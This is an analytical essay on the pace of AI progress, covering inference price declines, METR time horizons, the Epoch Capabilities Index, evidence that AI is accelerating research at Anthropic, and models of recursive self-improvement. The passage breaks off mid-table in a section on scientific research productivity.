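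*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) includes a stricter model, in which better algorithms raise capability only if there is enough training compute to use them. A sudden leap in algorithms, perhaps because AI had taken over the research, would then bring only limited gains until developers built more data centres. The paper offers this as an extreme case, but it also says research has conclusively shown that past algorithmic progress helped more at larger scales. That claim seems too strong, given how far Gundlach and colleagues had to extrapolate.

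Slower growth in compute could also make new methods harder to find. An idea that helps only large models may look useless in a small test, and many ideas that work in small tests fail in large ones. Labs therefore need big experiments to find out which ideas work in large models. Improvements from better data might be less affected, but nobody has measured how much they depend on scale.

### Why the price of AI falls even faster

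AI costs money to run as well as to train. The price of running a trained model, known as inference, has fallen quickly for a given level of performance. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, looked for the cheapest way to reach fixed scores on five benchmarks, or standard tests, covering mathematics, science and games of skill. They found that the price fell about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. The annual fall was 7- to 10-fold for games and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics.

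In January 2025, an OpenAI reasoning model could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents. That fall is much faster than average, because prices drop most steeply when a level of performance is new. They fall about 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year after two years. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a level can charge a premium until competitors catch up.

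The 13-fold figure therefore combines cheaper chips, better algorithms, distillation and price competition. Cheaper chips explain only a small part of it. Their performance per dollar improves 1.49-fold a year, and dividing 13 by 1.49 leaves almost ninefold for everything else.

In *The Price of Progress* (2025), Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues tried to separate the causes, using prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They compared all models with open-weight models, which any company can download and offer to customers. Competition should keep the price of open-weight models close to the cost of running them, so a faster fall in price among all models suggests shrinking profit margins. They then divided out the falling cost of hardware. The table shows their results for GPQA Diamond and for a test based on AIME, an American school mathematics competition.

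| Yearly fall in price | GPQA Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 5.3-fold | 11.7-fold |
| From competition | 1.2-fold | 2.5-fold |
| From cheaper hardware | 1.4-fold | 1.4-fold |
| From algorithms, data and distillation | 3.2-fold | 3.3-fold |

The totals differ a lot between the tests but the bottom row hardly does, so most of the difference appears to come from competition. The estimates are rough (the 90% interval for the 3.2 is 1.5 to 6.8) and cover only models that were the best value when they came out. When Gundlach and colleagues included every open-weight model, the algorithmic gain on GPQA Diamond disappeared, perhaps because many developers were aiming for something else, such as speed.

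This threefold figure may not support the threefold estimates of training efficiency. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay, questions whether such figures measure the same thing. A developer can make a model cheaper to run by spending more on training it, which raises inference efficiency but lowers training efficiency.

### Cheaper access to old capabilities

When the price of achieving a fixed score falls, more people can afford something AI could already do, but the best AI can't necessarily do anything new. The clearest example is distillation, which can bring a large model's abilities to a much smaller one, but only after someone has trained the large model.

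*The Price of Progress* finds that running the top model on these benchmarks cost 3 to 18 times more each year, because newer models were larger and did more reasoning before answering. Among the best-value models, scores on GPQA Diamond improved only about half as fast at a constant price. Holding price constant made much less difference on AIME and on a software engineering test.

Customers may not see much of the saving either. AI companies usually charge by the token, a fragment of text about the length of a short word, and reasoning models use many more tokens per task. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds that the measured fall in AI prices depends heavily on the method, and it finds no established fall in the price of a completed task.

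Cheaper inference can still help developers create new capabilities. Reasoning models learn partly by attempting huge numbers of problems, so cheaper inference lets a lab run more attempts on the same budget. But the 13-fold price decline should not be multiplied by growth in physical compute. It measures what customers pay to use a model, which includes profit margins, and it already reflects better chips, which would then be counted twice.

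## Are AI capabilities themselves growing exponentially?

Researchers have two measures of AI capability that cover enough years to show a trend. One is the time horizon, the length of tasks that AI can complete, which has grown exponentially and now doubles every few months. The other is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score and has risen linearly. The two results are compatible because the same progress can look exponential on one scale and linear on another.

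### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, introduced the time horizon in March 2025. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method, which has four steps.

1. **Timing people.** Skilled professionals attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity while METR times them. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, it counts as a two-hour task. For 29% of the tasks METR had no valid human time and used an expert's estimate instead, according to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*.
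2. **Testing the model.** An AI model attempts each task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail.
3. **Fitting a curve.** METR fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near 100% success on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones.
4. **Plotting the trend.** The task length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's time horizon. METR plots it against the model's release date.

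The curve in the third step is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s)

where p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the 50% time horizon and s sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For example, a model with a two-hour horizon and s = 1 should pass 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The model's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always passed about a third, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR timed had little background knowledge of each task, so their times are closer to those of a new employee than to those of someone who knows the project.

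GPT-2 could complete tasks that take a programmer about two seconds. This horizon rose to four minutes with GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes with o1 in December 2024 and 12 hours with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, according to Timothy B. Lee's *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026).

### The doubling time has shortened

METR's estimates of the doubling time have fallen since 2025. The table converts them to yearly growth. The January figures come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, and the November figure comes from Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026).

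| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025, models since 2019 | 7 months | 3.3 times |
| January 2026, models since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| January 2026, models since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10 times |

The rows cover different years and different tasks, so they don't by themselves show that growth keeps speeding up. When METR revised its tasks in January, the doubling time for the whole period since 2019 stayed at 196 days. For models since 2023, it was 165 days on the old tasks and 131 on the new ones. So about half of the drop from 196 to 131 days came from starting the trend later, and the other half from changing the tasks. November's doubling time of 3.6 months is also longer than January's figure for models since 2024, which was based on few models.

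The estimates suggest that growth sped up around 2024. Epoch AI found a clear acceleration in several measures at about the time the first reasoning models came out. These models are trained on problems whose answers a computer can check, as in mathematics and programming, so progress on tasks that are harder to check may not have sped up as much.

METR also compared different curves fitted to the horizons of models released between 2019 and March 2025. An exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that becomes infinite on a definite date. METR rejects an S-curve because it has seen no slowdown, but an S-curve also looks exponential while it is far below its ceiling. The comparison also predates most of the recent models. If growth did speed up around 2024, a single exponential no longer describes the whole period well, and the most natural replacement is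 a slower exponential followed by a faster one.

### Longer tasks and tasks that need judgment

By early 2026 the best models were passing most of METR's tasks, so METR built a new set. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) introduced it in November. The new set includes tasks that should take people far longer than those in the old set, and tasks that are more open-ended. Faisal reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

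Models did worse on tasks that call for judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

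Designing a useful test is closer to what a senior researcher does than fixing a program is, so these results matter for whether AI can take over research. But performance was measured at only one point in time. Repeated tests are needed to find out whether models are improving at such tasks as fast as they are at coding, but from a lower starting point, or hardly at all.

Evidence from other fields is mixed. METR found similar exponential trends in several of them, although the time horizons were very different. The method works less well where the time a task takes humans is a poor guide to how hard it is for AI. If a model is about as likely to pass a ten-hour task as a ten-minute one, its time horizon means very little. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's study of video understanding and a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues of a broad range of economically relevant tasks as two cases where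 human time is a poor guide.

### Why the ECI rises in a straight line

A single benchmark is a poor measure of long-run progress because it can distinguish between models only while they get some questions right and others wrong. Timothy B. Lee reports that GPT-3 scored 44% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while GPT-4 scored 86% and GPT-4.1 scored 90%. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model cannot legitimately score much above 93%. MMLU scores have nearly stopped rising even though AI is still improving.

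*A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gets round this by statistically linking many benchmarks. If an older and a newer model have both taken an easy test, and the newer one has also taken a harder test, the overlap shows how much harder the second test is. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* uses this method to put models on a single scale.

The best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models, according to Epoch AI. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Astra's two-point lead equals less than two months of progress at 14 points a year. Astra scored 170 on mathematics alone and 164 on software engineering, a gap equal to about five months of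 progress at the same rate.

Linear growth on the ECI and exponential growth in METR's time horizon can describe the same improvement. Both measures are based on item-response theory, the statistics behind many school tests, in which the chance of success depends on the gap between a test-taker's ability and the difficulty of the question. METR's curve has this form if ability is the logarithm of the time horizon and difficulty is the logarithm of the task's length, so each doubling of the horizon adds the same amount to ability.

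The table shows a hypothetical model whose horizon keeps doubling. The index rises ten points with each doubling, and the last column uses METR's formula with s = 1.

| Time horizon | Index score | Success on one-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 100 | 20% |
| 30 minutes | 110 | 33% |
| 1 hour | 120 | 50% |
| 2 hours | 130 | 67% |
| 4 hours | 140 | 80% |
| 8 hours | 150 | 89% |
| 16 hours | 160 | 94% |

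Progress is exponential in the first column, steady in the second and slowing by the end of the third. With real data, if the ECI gains 14 points in a year and horizons grow tenfold over the same year, each doubling of the horizon corresponds to about four ECI points.

### What survives a change of scale

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal units. A one-point gain on a benchmark might be a trivial improvement or a huge one, whereas one degree Celsius is always the same difference in temperature. If Lewis is right, and it is hard to see which measure would be a counterexample, the claim that AI capability is growing exponentially is neither true nor false until someone specifies a scale.

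Some conclusions hold on any scale that ranks models in the same order as the ECI, including which of two models is ahead and by how many months. It therefore makes sense to say that one company is six months behind another, but not that its model is 20% less capable, because that percentage depends on the scale.

A sudden change of pace also appears on any smooth scale. Stretching or squeezing the scale at a given level of ability affects the speeds just before and just after the change equally, so their ratio stays the same. On any such scale, reasoning models started out improving a little over twice as fast as other models (14 points a year against 6). Gradual acceleration can disappear, because a different scale can straighten the curve.

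Time horizons have still grown exponentially when measured in hours of human work, which are a real unit. But multiplying the human time by the same factor doesn't always make tasks harder for AI by the same amount. When Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models, they found that tasks that take people two minutes were about as difficult for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of human time. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

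Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it to hours. After rescaling, the results were almost identical to METR's published horizons. METR's chart may therefore be a chart of ability labeled in hours, which makes its agreement with the ECI less surprising. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend, but they warn that the relationship between task length and difficulty may change for tasks longer than those in METR's old set, which stopped at about 30 hours. If difficulty levels off again past that length, horizons could rise sharply with little real improvement. If it rises more steeply, horizons could stall while models keep getting better.

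### How far the measurements can be trusted

METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable on its old set of tasks. Locating the 50% point requires tasks that a model fails as well as tasks it passes, and few of the old tasks were so long that the best models failed them. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from about 5 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Timothy B. Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved the model's estimate, then about 14.5 hours, to 8 or 20 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) concluded by March that Opus 4.6 had shown a January forecast to be much too conservative, but still did not take the model's exact horizon literally.

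Longer tasks are expensive to test. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and few experienced programmers can take a month off work to do it. In January, METR had human timings for only five of its 31 tasks that take eight hours or longer.

Horizon estimates also depend on the choice of curve. In a March 2026 research note, METR recalculated the horizon of Opus 4.6 as if the model had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the assumed performance was better than the real one. A few failures on easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve, which moved its 50% point to longer tasks. Other reasonable curves lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 35%. Excluding the tasks that METR had made public lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%.

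Errors in estimating how long tasks take humans add more noise. METR thinks 80% of its estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. It is more likely to have overestimated the tasks that appear longest, which inflates the time horizons of the best models. Correcting for this might lower those horizons by about 30%, but METR cannot rule out any reduction between 0% and 60%.

These errors affect the trend much less than they affect the individual horizons. The horizon grew from four minutes for GPT-4 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which is about 7.5 doublings in 35 months, or one every 4.7 months. If the true figure for Opus 4.6 were only six hours, there would be one fewer doubling, or one every 5.4 months.

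*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis from late November, reached a similar result after accounting for uncertainty in human timings and for failed human attempts. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves were much less stable, rising by 28 to 47% when failed human attempts counted. A consistent error as large as the usual difference between two people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But if every horizon is wrong by the same factor, the doubling time stays the same.

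ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to its stronger programmers. If it did, the long tasks would look shorter than they are, and horizons would be growing faster than the chart shows.

The choice of tasks affects the slope more than human timings do. In January's revision, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53. Its horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. As a result, estimated yearly growth since 2023 rose from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold. Horizons on software tasks have almost certainly been growing exponentially, or close to it, but doubling times of three months and five months are both still plausible.

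### How much of this carries over to real work

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. They have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and they don't require knowledge of earlier discussions with colleagues. METR found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and that they score substantially lower when people judge the work as a whole than when automated checks are used.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of its research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely with the type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of the time at writing code for running trained models.

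These figures imply a 50% horizon of a little over two hours, compared with about 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra on METR's tasks. In September, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* had announced an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The two-hour horizon is consistent with that announcement only if the agents often fail at tasks that long.

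*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmark horizons badly overstate what AI can do in practice. Naam compares horizons at 80% success, which are shorter than those at 50%. For the same models, benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. The best model available on 1 September had a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours by Naam's calculation, which is 133 times the real-work horizon from OpenAI's data (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the one from Google's (about nine minutes).

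One of the three objections Naam discusses is that the ECI may not be the right measure. Naam converted these models' ECI scores into horizons instead of using METR's measurements of the models, and the conversion may fail at the top of the scale, where METR's older data were weakest. The 26.7 hours does look too high. For Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon was roughly a tenth of the 50% horizon. By the same ratio, a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would have an 80% horizon of about four hours, which is still about 20 times OpenAI's 12 minutes.

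Another objection is that Anthropic, which has released less data, may be far ahead. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that progress there had sped up, but Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) puts the new rate at about twice the earlier one. The public ECI scores of the two companies' models are so close that a twentyfold difference in real work seems unlikely, unless Anthropic's unreleased models are much better.

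The third objection is that some tasks in real research are impossible. A researcher may ask an agent to get an idea to work when it can't, whereas METR chooses tasks that have a solution. If 15% of tasks are impossible, an agent must complete 94% of the others to succeed on 80% overall. With s = 1 in METR's formula, this cuts the 80% horizon by 75% but the 50% horizon by only 30%. So impossible tasks could explain a good part of Naam's gap, and the 50% horizon is the safer figure to compare.

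Naam's claim about growth matters more than the size of the gap. If horizons grow tenfold a year in real work as well as on benchmarks, a 20-fold gap puts real work about 16 months behind benchmarks, and a 33-fold gap puts it about 18 months behind. But Naam finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts. Harder assignments might explain the slower growth, and OpenAI reported in September that its agents were taking on increasingly complex work. A constant share of impossible tasks would not explain it, since that would shorten every horizon by the same factor.

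OpenAI's results on two- to four-hour tasks suggest faster growth. The rise in success rate from 23% to 46% in seven months implies, with s = 1, that the 50% horizon grew about 2.9-fold, doubling every 4.6 months. With the flatter curve that fits Opus 4.6, the horizon would have grown faster than METR's trend. Agents may therefore be getting better at long tasks while still failing a persistent share of short ones. That would help companies where a person checks the results but do much less for work that AI has to do reliably on its own.

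## Is AI speeding up its own development?

AI companies increasingly use their own models to write code, run experiments and analyse results. If this work makes the next model cheaper to run or better at research, the company gets more research out of the same computers, which may lead to a better model still. Other technologies have had similar feedback. Engineers have long used computers to design better chips, yet chip progress has needed more and more engineers. AI could be different because the models themselves can do the research.

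There is fairly good evidence that AI already speeds up its own development, but it is much less clear whether the gains would keep compounding if companies stopped adding chips and people.

### METR's study of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence comes from a study that METR published on 5 November 2026. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not be surprised by a speedup of around 1.3 or 3 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

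The public part of the case rests on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data give 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been understated, or that Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do.

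Mowshowitz notes that the data from public models alone could also fit a single jump when Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos, with the same trend before and after. The unreleased internal models don't fit that explanation, because their scores continue along a steeper line.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, although other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025. AI on its own could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, but Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

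Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety. METR took no payment but used free tokens from Anthropic. One member of its team had declined a job offer from the company, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

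Anthropic's public statements about its research speed were more cautious than its private ones, even though an AI company might want investors to believe that its research is accelerating. In August it reported that AI had made its research much faster, though less than twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that an unpublished version of that document gave a central estimate just below two and said the company might plausibly exceed it. METR calculated that one of the private indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The evidence that progress has sped up therefore seems fairly solid, but the share due to AI is an informed guess.

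### How much faster the researchers would have to work

AI has to speed up research labour by much more than a factor of two to double overall progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why in three steps.

Better methods are only one source of progress, so doubling the overall pace through better methods alone requires them to improve more than twice as fast. Suppose effective compute doubles 3.9 times a year, with 2.3 doublings from extra chips and 1.6 from better methods. If chip growth stays the same, doubling that pace requires 5.5 doublings a year from better methods, about 3.5 times as many as before. Cotra makes somewhat different assumptions and uses a factor of two to three.

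Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, research output is proportional to the square root of their product. With the same compute, doubling output then takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so labour must keep growing faster just to hold the new pace. Cotra estimates a labour speed-up of very roughly tenfold. Anthropic staff informally report about twelvefold.

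The agreement between the two numbers is weaker evidence than it seems, because the calculation is sensitive to its assumptions. If labour mattered twice as much as compute, tripling output would take about five times the labour instead of nine. Self-reports may also be too high. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that the eightfold increase in daily lines of code by the company's engineers almost certainly overstates their gain in productivity. In October, OpenAI's agents, working without help, still failed at more than half of the company's two- to four-hour research tasks. AI could still speed up research a lot if people can spot those failures quickly, but a tenfold speed-up across all research work would be remarkable.

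### New forecasts of full automation

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, revised its forecasts five days after METR's study came out. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI alone now makes Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. This is close to the 1.72 (1 + 0.8 × 0.9) that results if progress runs at 1.9 times the old rate and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. The same calculation gives 1.3 if the overall speed-up is 1.4, and about 1.2 to 2.6 across the range that METR would find unsurprising.

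The group's main forecast is for a "Superhuman AI Researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on a team of the best human researchers with no AI. In August Daniel Kokotajlo, the member who expected the fastest progress, gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Now all the forecasters expect it in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. They used several methods:

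| Method | Date of Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growing effect of each ECI point on research | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's data on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extending self-reported gains in labour exponentially | Mid-2028 |

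The agreement among these dates is weaker evidence than five independent forecasts would be, because the methods draw on overlapping data, much of it from Anthropic. The February date is especially uncertain. Even under Kokotajlo's assumptions, the modeled probability of a speed-up this large by November was less than 4%, so the date comes from a small set of runs. If METR's estimate is too high, or the model leaves out something important, those runs are the wrong ones to keep. The group investigated why its model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion.

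Still, a surprise of that size should move forecasts earlier, and the slowest of the five methods also puts full automation earlier than the group's August view did. The assumption that nobody slows down matters too. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic's chief executive called for a slower pace in September.

### When progress would keep accelerating

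Early automation doesn't guarantee that progress will keep speeding up afterwards. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) considers METR's study strong evidence for earlier automation but only moderate evidence for lasting acceleration.

The usual test for lasting acceleration uses a number called r, the returns to research. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort ever put into AI software doubles. If r is above 1, each round of research improves efficiency by more than the next round needs, and progress accelerates. If r is below 1, progress slows unless additional people or chips compensate.

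In the growth equation that includes research effort, dS/dt = R^λ × S^(1−β), r equals λ/β, so r is above 1 exactly when β is smaller than λ. The table shows how doubling times change once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, when λ is 1.

| Returns to research (r) | Length of each doubling compared with the last |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 200% |
| 0.8 | 119% |
| 1 | 100% |
| 1.2 | 89% |
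| 2 | 71% |

Population growth accelerated over a long stretch of human history. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) reports that the world's population took 1,100 years to double from 200 million, but only 40 years to double from 3.2 billion. A larger population grew more food and also found better ways to farm. The acceleration ended, as it eventually must in any system with limits.

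### Estimates of the returns

Davidson and colleagues collect estimates of r for several kinds of software. These are about 0.8 for chess programs, 1.1 for linear programming (a method of optimisation), 1.4 for training image-recognition models and 3.5 for general problem-solving programs. These figures count only efficiency. In 2025, Davidson and Houlden estimated r at 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, after adjusting upward for the value of new capabilities and downward for limited experiment compute.

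From this evidence, Davidson and colleagues estimate a chance of about 50% that software improvements alone would produce accelerating progress. They also estimate the chance of acceleration from two slower feedback loops: about 65% for AI that designs better chips, because r for chip technology seems to be around 4, and about 80% for AI and robots that build more chips. They think acceleration is about 90% likely if all three loops are running. These estimates assume that AI has fully automated the work and that no regulation or other human constraint interferes.

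The 50% is a judgement about r, whose plausible range spans the threshold. Chess programs and image recognition may also be poor guides to language models. A more basic problem is that these fields gained faster computers over the years as well as more researchers. Some of the progress that the estimates attribute to research effort may have come from larger or more numerous experiments. If so, r would be lower with a fixed stock of chips.

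Efficiency gains that appear only at scale could lower r further. Nobody knows what share of the measured doublings in efficiency happened because training runs were getting larger. If it was half, an r of 1.4 would fall to 0.7 once compute stopped growing, and the loop would fade instead of accelerating.

### Chips for experiments

Economists have also objected that even if AI supplied unlimited ideas, there would be too few chips to test them all. If a lab has a hundred times as many researchers and the same number of chips, each researcher can run a hundredth as many experiments. Better researchers would choose experiments more carefully, stop failed ones earlier and learn more from small tests. How much this helps depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, which measures how easily one can replace the other. Cotra's square-root formula assumes an elasticity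 of 1, so extra labour always helps, but with diminishing returns. If the elasticity is below 1, a fixed stock of chips eventually caps research output, however many AI researchers there are.

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate this elasticity in 2025 from the records of leading AI labs, using two specifications that gave opposite results. Labour and compute readily substitute for each other in one, but are strong complements in the other, which allows for experiments near the frontier getting bigger. If they are strong complements, a shortage of chips would hold research back. Which result holds depends on whether useful experiments can stay small. Better algorithms let a lab run more small experiments on the same chips, but that gain disappears if experiments must grow along with the best models.

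Extra AI labour has roughly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, which rules out the most pessimistic view, that chips already cap research completely. Davidson agrees but adds that the limit could still appear later, which was always the more plausible objection. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but that part of its analysis is redacted. Anthropic's spending on compute has also been growing about fourfold a year, so its experience is not evidence of what would happen with a fixed stock of chips.

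### Why efficiency and capability both have to improve

Measuring AI progress with a single number hides another possible bottleneck. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that the standard equations implausibly allow enough copies of a weak model to replace any strong researcher. Tadepalli's model therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of research that a given amount of compute produces on those tasks.

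If AI becomes more efficient but can't do a larger share of research tasks, people eventually become the bottleneck, because the tasks are complements and research needs some of each. With Tadepalli's value of 0.61 for the elasticity of substitution between tasks, AI that can do half of them can raise research output to at most about six times what people would produce alone, even with unlimited AI labour. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, the limit is about 370 times.

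Improving only capability also fails, because the computers that run the AI researchers supply a fixed amount of labour, which is spread more thinly as more tasks are automated. If the computers can do the work of ten times the human staff, total research output cannot exceed eleven times the human level, even if AI can do nearly every task.

Lasting acceleration therefore requires returns above 1 for both capability and efficiency, and the lower of the two determines the outcome. Tadepalli estimates 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). In simulations that vary the uncertain inputs, progress keeps accelerating in 49% of cases. That share rises from zero in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth to 85% in the fifth with the fastest. Better measurements of efficiency would therefore help more than any other data, and published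 estimates differ by a factor of ten or more.

The 49% estimate is close to the earlier 50%, but it too depends on rough data. Its capability figure is based on METR's time horizons and treats task length as the main obstacle to automation. AI models do worse on tasks that need judgment, so the share of research they can automate may be growing more slowly than this figure implies. The estimate also leaves out shortages of compute for experiments and for training, either of which would lower the odds.

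### Has the loop become strong enough?

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026), nine economists and AI researchers calculate how much each gain in AI capability helps produce the next, which avoids estimating r. They trace the loop from better algorithms to better models to more research, and multiply the strengths of the links to get the strength of the loop. They then add the direct effect of past discoveries on new ones, which is usually negative because ideas get harder to find. Progress keeps accelerating on its own if a 1% improvement in algorithms raises the speed of further improvement by more than 1% in total.

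On these estimates, self-sustaining acceleration requires each extra ECI point to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Reports from engineers suggested a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents came out. At 14 ECI points a year, 9% per point compounds to about 3.3-fold a year, and 15% to about sevenfold. The calculation therefore showed no self-sustaining acceleration, though the gain per point appeared to be rising.

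METR's study suggests that it has risen further. If Cotra's tenfold gain in labour built up over 14 ECI points, each point would add about 18%, which is above the threshold. If it built up over 20 points, each would add 12%, which is below the threshold. The tenfold gain is itself uncertain, so the loop could now be above or below the threshold.

Automation produces a rising speed-up even when r is below 1, so observing one does not show that r is above 1. While AI is taking over a growing share of research tasks, research effort rises faster, and so progress speeds up. Once AI does all the tasks, automation can no longer add speed, and further acceleration depends on r.

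The temporary boost could still be very large. Suppose efficiency has been tripling every year, r is 0.8, and full automation multiplies research effort tenfold overnight. If progress rises in proportion to effort, efficiency at first grows ten times as fast, and then its growth gradually slows. Growth returns to its old pace after a little over three years, when efficiency has risen 10,000-fold. Without automation, the same gain would have taken more than eight years. Limits on experiments would make the boost smaller, but for the first year or two an outside observer would have trouble telling it from the start of an explosion.

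Even a self-sustaining loop may not improve AI equally at every task. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers a case in which AI rapidly gets better at optimising AI research benchmarks but gains much less at other valuable work. METR's finding of a doubled pace covers only well-specified tasks, so it doesn't rule this out. A clearer test of the software loop may come if growth in the chip supply slows around 2028. If capabilities kept accelerating through such a slowdown, on messy tasks as well as well-specified ones, that would be much stronger evidence than the records of a company whose computing power is still growing fast.

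## Is AI raising scientific output?

AI could speed up its own development without doing much for medicine, materials or farming. Research in those fields matters more to the wider economy, but for about ninety years it has needed ever more researchers to keep progress steady. AI would have to make up for that decline in progress per researcher.

### The rising cost of progress

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) measures research productivity by dividing a technology's growth rate by the number of researchers working on it. If 100 researchers once raised crop yields by 2% a year and it now takes 400 to do the same, research productivity has fallen by 75%.

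For the whole US economy, the economists estimate the number of researchers by dividing investment in research, software and other intellectual property by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. They then compare the result with growth in total factor productivity (TFP). The table gives rates from the working-paper version, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017).

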